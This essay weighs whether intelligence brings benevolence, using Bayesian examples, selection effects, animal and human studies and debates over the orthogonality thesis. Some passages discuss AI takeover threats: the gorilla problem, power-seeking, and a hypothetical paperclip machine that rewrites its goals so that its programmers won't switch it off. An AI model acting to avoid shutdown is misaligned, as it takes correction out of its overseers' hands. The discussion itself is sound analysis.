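A worked example shows how much independence matters. Let θ be the share of some population that is benevolent, and suppose we start by considering every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. There is then a 10% chance that more than 90% of the population is benevolent. Now suppose we draw one member at random and it is benevolent. By Bayes' theorem, we weight each value of θ by the probability of this result, which is θ itself. After normalizing, the probability density is 2θ, and the chance that θ is above 0.9 is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

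Let θ be the share of a population that is benevolent, and suppose that every value of θ is equally likely at first. After n independent draws, all benevolent, the chance that θ is above 0.9 is 1 − 0.9^(n+1). This is 19% after one draw and over 99.99% after a hundred. But if the hundred are one case and 99 copies of it, the chance stays at 19%, because a copy is certain to match the original whatever θ is. Either way, we are certain from the first draw that at least one member of the population is benevolent.

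Animals lie somewhere between the hundred strangers and the hundred copies. Ané's 49 mammals were equivalent to roughly six independent cases, and six would give 52%. Her figure was for a different kind of trait, though, and may not apply here.

With so few cases, the answer also depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, which many statisticians prefer for estimating a share, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. Before any cases are observed, it gives a 20% chance that more than 90% are benevolent, and one benevolent case raises this to 40%. After a hundred independent benevolent cases, the choice hardly matters, since both priors give over 99.99%. People who see the same human kindness but reach very different estimates for other minds may simply have started with different priors.

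### Minds outside the sample

Suppose astronomers found a million planets where life began independently, each with one intelligent species, and all the species were benevolent. We could then be confident that evolved intelligent species are usually benevolent. We still couldn't say the same of minds that engineers build, because all the species would have come from natural selection and the conditions that regularly come with it, such as reproduction, kinship and death.

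A likelihood ratio makes the difficulty precise. This is the probability of the data if one hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if another is true. Suppose that one hypothesis is "intelligence brings benevolence" and the other is "social rearing brings benevolence". Let each say that a mind has a 90% chance of being benevolent if it has the cause in question, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. We examine a hundred intelligent people who grew up among others, and find that 90 are benevolent. Because all hundred have both causes, both hypotheses give every benevolent person a probability of 0.9 and every other person 0.1. The likelihood ratio is

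(0.9^90 × 0.1^10) / (0.9^90 × 0.1^10) = 1.

If we thought the two hypotheses equally likely before we met these people, we should still think so, and meeting a million more would not change that.

To separate them, we need a mind that has one cause but not the other. If an intelligent mind with no social rearing turned out to be benevolent, the ratio would be 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1 in favour of intelligence, and if it didn't, the ratio would be 9 to 1 in favour of rearing. One such mind would be better evidence on this question than all hundred people. No human can provide this test, because all humans depended on adults as children, though comparing people who grew up differently still has some value. An artificial mind that learned from human writing wouldn't be a clean test either, since the writing might give it some of what a child learns from company.

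Social rearing is only one rival explanation. Anything else that all known kind and intelligent creatures share, and that could plausibly make them kind, would pass the same test.

### The gorilla comparison

Humans are more intelligent than gorillas, and the survival of gorillas now depends largely on what humans decide to do. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell uses "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep their supremacy once machines are much more intelligent than they are. Some readers draw a frightening general rule from the comparison, that smarter species dominate less smart ones.

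The comparison shows that a more intelligent species can come to control the fate of a less intelligent one, and can do so without hating it, as when people clear a forest for farmland. But as a claim about how often this happens, the rule has the same faults as its optimistic counterpart. Chimpanzees, tigers and elephants are at our mercy, but these cases all involve the same dominant species, which became dominant only once. The rule fits other animals poorly, since leopards kill chimpanzees in some African forests and crows do not control the fate of pigeons. Narrowing the rule to species with advanced technology would leave only one case to support it.

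The likelihood ratio doesn't help either, because two hypotheses both predict what humans have done to gorillas. One is that intelligence brings domination. The other is that a long history of competing for food, land and mates brings domination in any species capable of it. Humans have both the intelligence and the history, so we can't tell from their record which hypothesis would apply to a machine that had only the intelligence.

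Anyone who rejects the rule that intelligence brings kindness because the cases are related and unrepresentative should also reject the rule that it brings domination. The two possibilities can still call for different decisions. An engineer who learns that a type of bridge can collapse has good reason to test it before letting traffic across, even without knowing how often such bridges fall. Learning that the same type can stand would be no reason to skip the test. The difference comes from how much harm a mistake could do. That harm doesn't make domination more probable than kindness, so the case for expecting domination needs other support, such as Russell's example of the coffee robot.

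### Only some species get to ask

Another distortion is that we are part of our own sample. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. The argument assumes that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. To test whether our own existence supports that assumption, the paper compares a case where human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life with a case where it develops on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. In both cases, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence developed. Given that someone is asking, the observation that it developed here therefore has a probability of 1 in either case, so it can't help us choose between them.

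Shulman and Bostrom suggest looking at what evolved outside our own line of descent. We could have existed without octopuses, crows and elephants, so their intelligence is some evidence that the early steps towards ours were not extremely unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom give echolocation as an example. Suppose we start with two equally likely views, that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours or that it evolves on all of them. Humans could exist without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second view a hundred times as likely as the first.

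But luck can also be hidden in what the separate lineages share. Octopuses and humans both have nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom take to have evolved only once. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use proteins called opsins that an early common ancestor already had. And if large brains could flourish on land only after an asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs, the intelligence of ravens, elephants and humans depended on the same accident.

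The same effect might hide the rarity of benevolence. Writing, science and philosophy depend on large numbers of individuals teaching and trusting one another over many generations. If only cooperative species get that far, every species that asks whether intelligent minds are cooperative will itself be a cooperative example, even if nearly all intelligent species are solitary or tyrannical and never develop writing. If benevolence is also required, our one case was certain to be benevolent whatever the true share is. In the worked example, the chance that over 90% are benevolent would then return from 19% to 10%.

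The filter need not be perfect to have a large effect. Let q be the share of intelligent species that are cooperative, and suppose that a cooperative species is c times as likely as any other to reach the point of asking. Among the species that ask, the cooperative share is

qc / (qc + 1 − q).

If only 1% of intelligent species are cooperative, but those species are a thousand times as likely as the others to reach the point of asking how intelligence relates to benevolence, they make up 91% of the species that ask.

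We can only guess how large this effect is, because nobody knows c, and it could be close to 1. A filter for cooperation would also favour benevolence only if real concern makes large-scale cooperation easier. Where the effect does operate, evidence from outside our own line is again worth more, because humans could have asked about kindness even if ravens that console their companions had never existed.

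Philosophers also disagree about what we can infer from our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom describe two leading views with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this setup and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. A random person is certain to be in one of those rooms on heads and has a 1% chance of it on tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by the same factor, so the odds become even.

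The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be far more observers like us. It does not support benevolence in the same way, because it favours a larger number of observers like us, not a larger share. A galaxy with a thousand intelligent species, ten of them cooperative, has as many cooperative species as a galaxy with ten intelligent species that are all cooperative. If only cooperative species ask the question, and their populations are similar, the assumption gives no reason to prefer the second galaxy. Many people also find some of the assumption's consequences hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom note that anyone who starts with even a tiny positive probability that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it.

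### The missing ruins

Jacob Cannell runs into the same selection effect in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. Some writers compare evolution to an AI developer who fails, because it selected humans for passing on their genes and humans invented contraception. Cannell replies that humans are a spectacular success for their genes when judged by numbers, scoring more than ten thousand times higher than a typical great ape species. A real failure would be a species that became intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out.

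He concedes that we wouldn't be here if intelligence had led our own ancestors to extinction, so our survival is weak evidence that it seldom does. But he argues that if intelligence often led to extinction, we should expect to dig up signs of intelligent dinosaurs or the remains of elephant cities, and we haven't.

This is a sensible way round the problem because it looks for evidence that could have been unfavourable. The strength of that evidence depends on how often intelligence arises. Suppose there was only a 1% chance that any earlier species on Earth would become intelligent enough to leave ruins. Then even if every such species was bound to die out, there was a 99% chance of finding no ruins, so their absence would be almost no evidence that intelligent species survive. A commenter on the essay likewise listed the rarity of intelligence as a rival explanation. The commenter also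 suggested that intelligent species usually move beyond biology altogether, so there is only ever one such transition to observe, and it is ours.

Cannell's measure of success is also very different from benevolence. A species can be numerous and cruel, and the other great apes have fared badly as humans have succeeded. If we found that intelligent species rarely die out, we would know that intelligence is compatible with having many descendants, but we still wouldn't know how such species treat others.

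### Assuming that we are typical

One reply is that perhaps we should assume humans are typical of intelligent life, in kindness as in everything else, because astronomers have repeatedly found that our position in the universe is nothing special. The Earth orbits an ordinary star in an ordinary part of a galaxy.

The assumption that humans are typical has to specify a population. If humans are typical of species that ask philosophical questions, that leaves out the intelligent species that never ask them. If they are typical of all species that evolve intelligence, the assumption already rules out the selection effect it was meant to address. If they are typical of all intelligent minds, including machines that nobody has built yet, the assumption takes the disputed conclusion for granted. Even where the assumption is fair, it adds very little evidence, because a typical member of a population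 is at best like one random draw, and one random draw gave 19% in the worked example.

Astrobiologists have already had this argument. *Observer selection effects* lists coincidences that may have made our existence possible, from an unusually stable star to a Jupiter-like planet that deflects comets, and points out that every intelligent species would find similar coincidences in its own past. In 2012 the astrophysicists David Spiegel and Edwin Turner examined a popular argument that life must start easily because it appeared so early in the Earth's history. They pointed out that intelligence takes a long time to evolve, so creatures like us could perhaps only have arisen on a planet where life began early. When they allowed for this, they found that the early start was consistent with life being extremely rare, and that their estimates depended mostly on the prior they chose.

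Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam directly criticised the assumption of typicality in 2023. They calculated that the appearance of life at least once on Earth sets only weak limits on the probability of life, and that the choice of prior again influences the answer most. They also found that a huge number of habitable planets would not by itself make life common, because the chance of life starting on each one could be correspondingly small.

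Spiegel and Turner argue that finding one microbe that arose independently of known life, whether on Mars or in an overlooked place on Earth, would be much stronger evidence than life's early start on Earth that life is not extremely rare.

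## What comparisons across species and people have found

Related species are a poor guide to what share of intelligent minds are benevolent, but comparing them can show whether concern for others tends to rise with intelligence. This requires giving many species the same test. For a long time, researchers mostly used different tests for different species, which made the results hard to compare because small changes in procedure could make the same species look generous or selfish.

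### Primates that feed their neighbours

In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) used the same procedure to test 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of Swiss kindergarten children. A board carrying food stood just out of reach. Anyone who pulled a handle brought the food close enough for the rest of the group, but the puller was too far away to take any, and the board slid back when the puller let go. The animals first learned to use the board to feed themselves. They then had five sessions of 70 trials, alternating with sessions without food to check whether they simply liked pulling. If a group kept giving food to the end, the researchers blocked access to it with a mesh to see whether the pulling would stop when nobody could eat.

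Each species' score was the percentage of trials, over the last two sessions, in which food reached another group member. Burkart and colleagues tried to predict this score from brain size (their stand-in for cognitive ability), tolerance of others at food, cooperative hunting, strong social bonds, and how much care infants receive from anyone other than their mother. Adjusting their regressions for shared ancestry made little difference.

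Shared infant care was by far the best predictor. Among the 14 nonhuman species, those with larger brains gave slightly less, but this weak link disappeared once the model included infant care. The brain-size model scored 19.9 points worse than the infant-care model on a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. By the standard conversion, e^(19.9/2), the data support the infant-care model about 21,000 times as strongly, though 14 species are too few to take that number literally.

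The children's giving differed by only 0.85 standard deviations from the level predicted by their species' childcare, based on a line fitted to the other primates. Humans have much larger brains than the other 14 species, so if intelligence drove giving, the children might have given far more than predicted. However, a score can't exceed 100%, so the test had limited room to show any extra generosity.

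The puller gains nothing from pulling, so this test comes closer to measuring benevolence than most. It doesn't rule out habit or the hope of a later favour from a group member. Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, also doubt that the behaviour has much to do with life in the wild. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys whose groups share the care of infants, gave a lot in the experiment. But wild adults rarely hand food to other adults, and most transfers go to young animals that beg for food or steal it, often while the adult resists. By contrast, *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes captive marmosets holding out food and calling the young to take it.

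The result applies at most to primates that live in groups. Extending it to intelligent minds in general would require showing how infant care affects a species' motives, and whether anything similar could happen in a mind with no infants to care for.

Another problem is the small number of cases. According to *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, helpers as well as parents feed the young extensively in only two groups of primates: humans, and the marmosets and tamarins. That is close to the single-event problem, and correcting for ancestry doesn't solve it. Burkart and colleagues measured care on a graded scale that includes help from fathers, so the other species add some information. But Thornton and colleagues object to this too, because a father feeding his own offspring differs from a helper feeding someone else's.

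### One group is not a species

The primate experiment tested a single group for 11 of its 15 species. Kaufhold and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Why intergroup variation matters for understanding behaviour*, warn that a single group may not be typical of its species, particularly in traits like generosity, which depend more on willingness than on ability.

*Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2021) found that chimpanzees would provide juice for group members, whereas some researchers had concluded from earlier experiments that chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of others. The study gave three groups at a sanctuary in Zambia a button that released fruit juice from a distant fountain, so a chimpanzee couldn't push and drink at the same time. The 29 regular users pushed the button more often when group members could drink than when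 the juice flowed outside the enclosure, and they pushed it more as the weeks went by. The groups differed in how much they gave, and those whose members tolerated one another better around food tended to be more generous.

The chimpanzees' motives are less clear. In 1,174 of 3,636 pushes, the animal then joined or moved towards the others at the fountain, apparently hoping for juice. The increase over time remained when van Leeuwen and colleagues excluded those pushes, but they say their design can't separate concern for others from other motives.

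Bonobos did worse than chimpanzees, although they are just as closely related to us and have a gentler reputation. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, gave thirteen bonobos two tests, including a version of the food board, and found no generosity among the adults in either. This was one zoo group, and the chimpanzee results suggest that another might behave differently. These studies cover only some captive groups of two ape species, but they show that apes with similar brains can differ widely in how much they give, which is hard to explain by intelligence alone.

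### Crows and parrots

Birds provide a better check on the primate result because helping at the nest has evolved in several separate branches of the crow family. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, adapted the food board for 72 birds of eight species. A bird that landed on one perch tipped a seesaw and brought food within reach of a second perch. Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, tested four distantly related parrot species the same way. The table gives the percentage of trials in the last two sessions in which another bird got the food. Where there are two figures, they come from two groups of the same species.

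| Species | Do helpers assist at the nest? | Food delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | 98%, 64% |
| Carrion crow | Yes | 57% |
| Eclectus parrot | Yes | 98% |
| Blue-headed macaw | No | 94% |
| Galah | No | 78% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | 70%, 0% |
| Jackdaw | No | 33% |
| African grey parrot | No | 25% |
| Raven | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | 16% |
| Rook | No | 2% |
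| Siberian jay | No | 0%, 0% |

The crow-family figures include only birds that landed more often when they could feed another bird than in control sessions. The parrot figures include every bird, so parrots may look more generous than they would under the stricter rule.

In the crow family, species with helpers gave more, and the association held in a model that allowed for shared ancestry. The effect came mainly from females. Males gave more in species that nest in colonies. These findings are somewhat fragile, because the model was no longer robust when Horn and colleagues repeated the analysis without the jackdaws.

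The parrot evidence is thinner, with only one group for each species. The eclectus parrot, the only species with helpers, landed on the feeding perch more often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). Tolerance at food significantly predicted landings (p = 0.026). Brucks and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of having helpers from that of tolerance, because the eclectus was also the most tolerant species. In an earlier test with tokens, African greys gave freely and blue-headed macaws did not, the reverse of their order here.

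Every sixth trial let the bird on the feeding perch eat, and two eclectus parrots and two galahs learned that they could make that trial come sooner by repeatedly stepping on the perch in the control sessions. Without those birds, the share of trials in which eclectus parrots delivered food across all sessions fell from 99% to 49%. Brucks and colleagues report that their main results remained similar, but some of the apparent generosity may have come from birds trying to get food for themselves.

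Neither study tested intelligence as a predictor. Even a larger version would cover only two families of birds, which share a distant ancestor with primates and, like them, raise their young. Extending the result to all intelligent minds would require explaining why nests, colonies and helpers should matter to a mind that evolved without them.

### Self-control

In 2014, MacLean and colleagues made the largest comparison of cognitive ability, testing 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it and had to search in the new place. In the other, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube without bumping into the side. After correction for shared ancestry, absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, ahead of brain volume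 relative to body size. Among primates, species with more varied diets did better, but those living in larger groups did not.

The study gives evidence about intelligence, or one part of it, but no direct evidence about benevolence or even cooperation. An animal with good self-control can refrain from snatching food from an infant, but it can also wait beside a mouse hole for prey. Conclusions about kindness would require separate evidence of what animals use their self-control for. The findings apply at most to birds and mammals, and the sample included very few birds.

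Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, suggest such a use. Monkeys and apes that live in stable groups have to stop feeding when the others move on, and to hold back from fights that could split the group. Dunbar and Shultz reanalysed published experiments, including the 2014 data, and cite earlier evidence that primates with larger brains have better self-control, a pattern that may not hold for birds or other mammals. They also question whether all tests of "self-control" measure one ability, since five such tasks given to the same primates fell into two clusters. Unlike MacLean and colleagues, they did not correct for shared ancestry, because earlier analyses had found it made no difference. Even if they are right about the social role, an animal that restrains itself to keep its group together may simply benefit from being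 safer in a group.

Birds complicate the link between self-control and brain size. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these three birds match great apes in this kind of self-control despite their much smaller brains. In the table above, the same three species delivered between none and 70% of the food. Species with high self-control can evidently still differ widely in how much they give.

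### Killing within a species

A species that gives little might still be peaceful. In 2016 José María Gómez and colleagues gathered records of deaths in 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share caused by members of the same species. The average was about 0.3%. They used humans' place on the mammal family tree alone to predict a figure of about 2% for us, which is similar to their estimates for the ancestors of primates and apes. So a species' relatives are a useful guide to how violent it is. Lethal violence was also more common in species that were both social and territorial, which suggests that social life does not reliably make animals kind.

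*Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) compared 100 group-living primate species, including humans, and treated mild aggression, the killing of adults and the killing of infants separately. Shared ancestry had a weaker effect on mild aggression than on lethal aggression, and its effect was strongest for the killing of adults. A species that often shows mild aggression does not necessarily kill often, so a single scale of aggressiveness would be misleading.

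Even among closely related macaque species, the share of deaths caused by members of the same species ranges from 0 to 3.47% in the data used by *Photoregulatory functions drive variation in eye coloration across macaque species*. The paper cautions that many of these killings are infanticides, which may reveal little about how adults treat one another.

These studies measure harm, and an animal that doesn't kill its neighbours isn't necessarily benevolent. It may seldom meet them, or it may spare them because they would fight back. The studies cover mammals in general and group-living primates in particular, and they compare ancestry and social life more than intelligence. To estimate how often intelligent minds kill, we would need to know how violence varies with intelligence and whether that pattern holds in minds that don't compete for mates or territory.

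### Psychopathy and intelligence in people

Differences in ancestry and brain anatomy matter much less in comparisons between people than in comparisons between species. If intelligence brought concern for others, the most callous people would tend to be the least intelligent.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest at most a slight tendency for more intelligent people to be less psychopathic. In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found no consistent link between psychopathy and general mental ability. In 2019, Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues used a larger collection of studies and found that people with more psychopathic traits scored slightly lower on intelligence tests. A correlation of −0.1, for example, would mean that intelligence accounted for 1% of the variation in psychopathy. The cunning psychopath of fiction isn't typical, and intelligence offers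 little protection against callousness.

A single small study can easily miss an effect of this size. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* (Bate, Boduszek and colleagues, 2014) found no significant direct link in 50 university students. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant.

Psychopathy is a closer measure of benevolence than success in a cooperative game, because it includes a lack of feeling for others. But Silverio, Lyons and Burton (2023), in *Dangerously Intelligent*, distinguish primary psychopathy, which is callous and unemotional, from secondary psychopathy, which is impulsive and risk-taking. They note that the primary kind is associated with success in education and careers, and the secondary kind with crime. A total psychopathy score combines both, so a weak link between intelligence and the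 total could be due more to impulsiveness than to lack of concern for others.

The meta-analyses describe people who take these tests, and their findings extend at most to humans in general, so they can't show what intelligence would do without a human brain and upbringing. But they are evidence that even when the other conditions are in place, more intelligence doesn't reliably bring more concern for others.

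### Cooperation that pays

Intelligence has a much clearer effect in experimental games, usually the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two players might earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

This changes when the game is repeated. Let p be the probability of another round after each one, and suppose the partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects. A player's expected total is 3/(1 − p) if he always cooperates and 5 + p/(1 − p) if he always defects. Cooperating does at least as well when p is 1/2 or more. At p = 0.75, for example, the totals are 12 for cooperating and 8 for defecting. A completely selfish player should then cooperate, if he is clever enough to look beyond the 5 he would get from the first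 betrayal.

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) put people into groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar, and had them play repeated games. In the long run, the more intelligent groups cooperated much more. The effect was strong in games where a quick gain led to a larger loss later. Proto and colleagues also grouped people by agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, and found that its effect on cooperation soon faded.

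This is what we would expect if intelligent people are better at working out that cooperation pays. It doesn't show that they care more or less about their partners. But in a follow-up, some of the same researchers told players about each other's intelligence (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*). Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players trusted partners of lower ability less. In another game, both players wanted to agree but preferred different outcomes. When the difference in payoffs was small, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome.

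The broadest group studied here is people playing for money under rules they can't change. The findings could apply to intelligent minds in general only if other minds also deal repeatedly with partners who can punish them.

### Intelligence, childcare and company

Intelligence is associated with more cooperation when cooperation benefits the cooperator. On measures closer to benevolence, its link with intelligence is weak or absent in people, and slightly negative in primates before the model includes infant care. Shared infant care is associated with giving in primates and the crow family, and tentatively in parrots. On balance, the data suggest that concern for others comes from rearing and social life rather than from intelligence itself.

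"Rearing" here can refer to a species' evolutionary history or to an individual animal's life. The comparisons between species concern evolutionary history. Where animals had to help raise the young, natural selection may have favoured those inclined to give. This does not show that any clever creature would become kind if it were brought up in a family. The chimpanzee groups are better evidence for the effect of company during an animal's own life, but those groups also differed in other ways, and the animals were not randomly assigned to them.

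Shared care might explain why humans are both intelligent and kind. In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) argue that shared care came first, and that helpers later allowed mothers to raise large-brained children who took many years to mature. If so, the two traits have a common cause, and finding them together in humans is not evidence that intelligence produced kindness. Thornton and colleagues had already objected to an earlier version of this argument, on the grounds that spare energy need not go into brains. Marmosets and tamarins have plenty of help with their infants, but they have small brains for their body size and the highest reproductive output of any primates.

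## Orthogonality as a claim about what is possible

If concern for others comes mainly from rearing and social life, an intelligent mind with a different history might have none. The orthogonality thesis makes the much stronger claim that, in Bostrom's 2012 wording, "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". For example, the only final goal of a machine far more intelligent than any human could be to relieve suffering or to calculate more digits of pi.

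In logical terms, for almost every level of intelligence n and almost every final goal g:

possibly, ∃x (x has intelligence n and final goal g).

The thesis is therefore a list of possibility claims, one for each pairing of an intelligence level with a goal, and it includes no probabilities. The possible minds include some that are brilliant and kind, and others that are brilliant and indifferent to everyone. So if the thesis is true, high intelligence does not necessarily bring benevolence.

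The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself. The memory limit connects goals with intelligence in only one direction. A very simple mind might be unable to care about people's welfare, because caring may require some understanding of what people are, but a mind with that understanding won't necessarily care.

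In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis to logical possibility. He adds that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal, including one that respects humans. Elsewhere in the paper, he writes that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may be right, but it is a claim about difficulty and needs separate evidence.

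Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, because he thinks the original is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

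Armstrong also distinguishes two ways the orthogonality thesis could be wrong. There may be some goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have, which he calls incompleteness, or all such machines may end up with one of a few goals, which he calls convergence. Incompleteness is enough to refute the thesis, but people who expect intelligence to make machines kind need convergence on kind goals.

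### Making paperclips for pay

The best argument for the thesis describes how to construct an example. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky asks us to imagine aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and search for one that produced a lot. We would also keep ourselves fed and do whatever research might improve the factories.

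Suppose someone who wants only money will be paid 1,000,000 × N, where N is the number of paperclips. They choose the plan π with the highest expected payment, E[1,000,000 × N | π]. The same plan has the highest expected number of paperclips, E[N | π], because multiplying every plan's score by a million doesn't change which plan ranks first. A mind that chose this plan based on the number of paperclips, and carried it out without being paid, would need no knowledge or skill that the paid planner lacks.

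The argument also works for kind goals. If we could work out how to help people when offered a large payment, a mind could exist that does the same calculation and helps them without being paid.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, for any goal that a mind could work out how to achieve, there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because the only difficulty is in achieving the goal itself. Neither form covers impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Both forms require only that some possible design could have a given goal, not that every type of machine could.

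The strong form would be false if, for example, a mind could keep wanting paperclips only if it couldn't think clearly about itself, because otherwise it would notice that the goal was pointless. The paid planner would have no such handicap and could become more intelligent. Yudkowsky doubts that a mind that wants paperclips would need this handicap. He gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to be killed. Similarly, a paperclip maker offered the chance to become kind would refuse because it would foresee fewer paperclips.

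Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a longer copy of the article, considers the objection that arguing from the number of possible minds proves too much. If there are so many that some must want paperclips, then some brilliant minds must also believe that 2 + 2 = 5. This is a good objection to that argument but a poor one to the paperclip construction, because a mind that adds wrongly will make bad predictions, while one that wants paperclips can still predict as well as any other.

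The construction makes the large assumption that planning skill can be separated from everything else the human planner wants. A person who makes paperclips for money also has friends, fears and a sense, developed over a lifetime, of what is worth noticing. Researchers have described designs for agents whose goals can be chosen freely, but these need impractical amounts of computation. According to Arbital, the running time of the most advanced designs in early 2017 was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. If that meant 2^(2^n) steps for a statement of size n, a statement of size 10 would take 2^1024 steps, a number with 309 digits. Yudkowsky sees no reason why efficient versions should exist for kind goals and not for paperclips, but this argument is weaker evidence than an actual efficient version would be.

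In comments on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overconfident. Christiano thought it very likely that an agent with an arbitrary goal could be at least half as efficient as the best possible agent, but he called 99% confidence in even that weaker claim far too high. He also thought that human values were more likely than paperclips to be an exception to the orthogonality thesis. For instance, training might only be able to instil goals about what a machine senses directly, such as a reward signal. The thesis could therefore fail in a way that made kind machines harder to build.

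### Goals that change to win trust

Another way to make the thesis more precise is to specify the environments it covers. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use "strong" and "weak" differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong version says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in every environment. The weak version says that each such combination is possible in at least one environment. They argue against only the strong version.

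Suppose a machine promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. She has no reason to believe it, because once she has treated it well, it gains nothing by giving her the reward. But if it can visibly rewrite its own goals so that it hates to break its word, Alice will trust it, and it may get more of what it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that wants only paperclips, then changes its goals to give equal weight to its programmers' desires so that they won't switch it off. They also suggest that fierce competition among equally capable machines could leave the survivors with nearly identical goals.

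This could turn cooperation for gain into real concern, but only if others can at least partly see the machine's goals and the machine needs their goodwill. Miller and colleagues accept the full thesis for a machine that is by far the most powerful agent around, which is also when people would most want it to be kind.

### Possible, likely or independent

People use the orthogonality thesis to mean at least three things. The first is Bostrom's reading, which is a claim about what is possible. The second is that there is a substantial chance highly intelligent machines will not be benevolent. The third is that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so knowing how intelligent a mind is doesn't help you predict what it wants. The probability that a mind is benevolent would then be the same whatever its intelligence, or P(B | I) = P(B).

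The name "orthogonality" can be confusing because statisticians often call uncorrelated variables orthogonal. Some summaries of the thesis add to the confusion. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it as roughly the claim that intelligence and final goals have "no intrinsic relationship", then explains that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. A reader could easily take "no intrinsic relationship" to mean that intelligence and goals are independent, which is a much stronger claim than that training doesn't guarantee a particular goal.

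Suppose there are 500 brilliant machines and 500 dull ories. Of the brilliant machines, 499 are benevolent, while only one of the dull machines is. Every combination of the two traits exists, so every combination is possible, yet the traits are almost perfectly correlated. A machine picked at random has a 50% chance of being benevolent, and learning that it is brilliant raises the chance to 99.8%.

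The independence of intelligence and benevolence doesn't imply danger either. If 99% of minds at every level of intelligence were benevolent, the two would be independent, and a highly intelligent machine would almost certainly be benevolent. To conclude that it probably wouldn't be, we would also have to show that benevolence is rare. Some people try to do this by counting possible goals, which is a separate argument.

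Critics say that defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue only that unfriendly machines are possible, then write as if such machines were likely, and go back to claiming only that they are possible when someone objects. This criticism is fair against anyone whose only reason for expecting a dangerous machine is the thesis itself.

Defenders reply that they intend the thesis as an answer to people who think a sufficiently intelligent machine will discover morality and behave well. The mere possibility of an intelligent machine with bad goals is enough to answer them, because it means safety must come from something besides intelligence. To argue that danger is likely, defenders add other premises, often that an agent with almost any goal has reason to seek power. That premise is also disputed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reports that critics had shown there was not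 yet a satisfactory general formal statement of the premise or a formal argument for it.

Another reply is that independence is a reasonable starting assumption, which we should revise as we learn how people build machines. Armstrong suggests something similar in what he calls a Bayesian version of the thesis, which says that, as far as we know now, we could build superintelligent machines with more or less any goal, if we can build them at all. He expects this version to narrow as AI develops, so that by the time such machines are close, the likely outcomes will be the goals their designers want or particular kinds of error. This is a sensible way to treat ignorance, but our not knowing of a connection between intelligence and kindness doesn't show that there is none.

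### What evolved minds add

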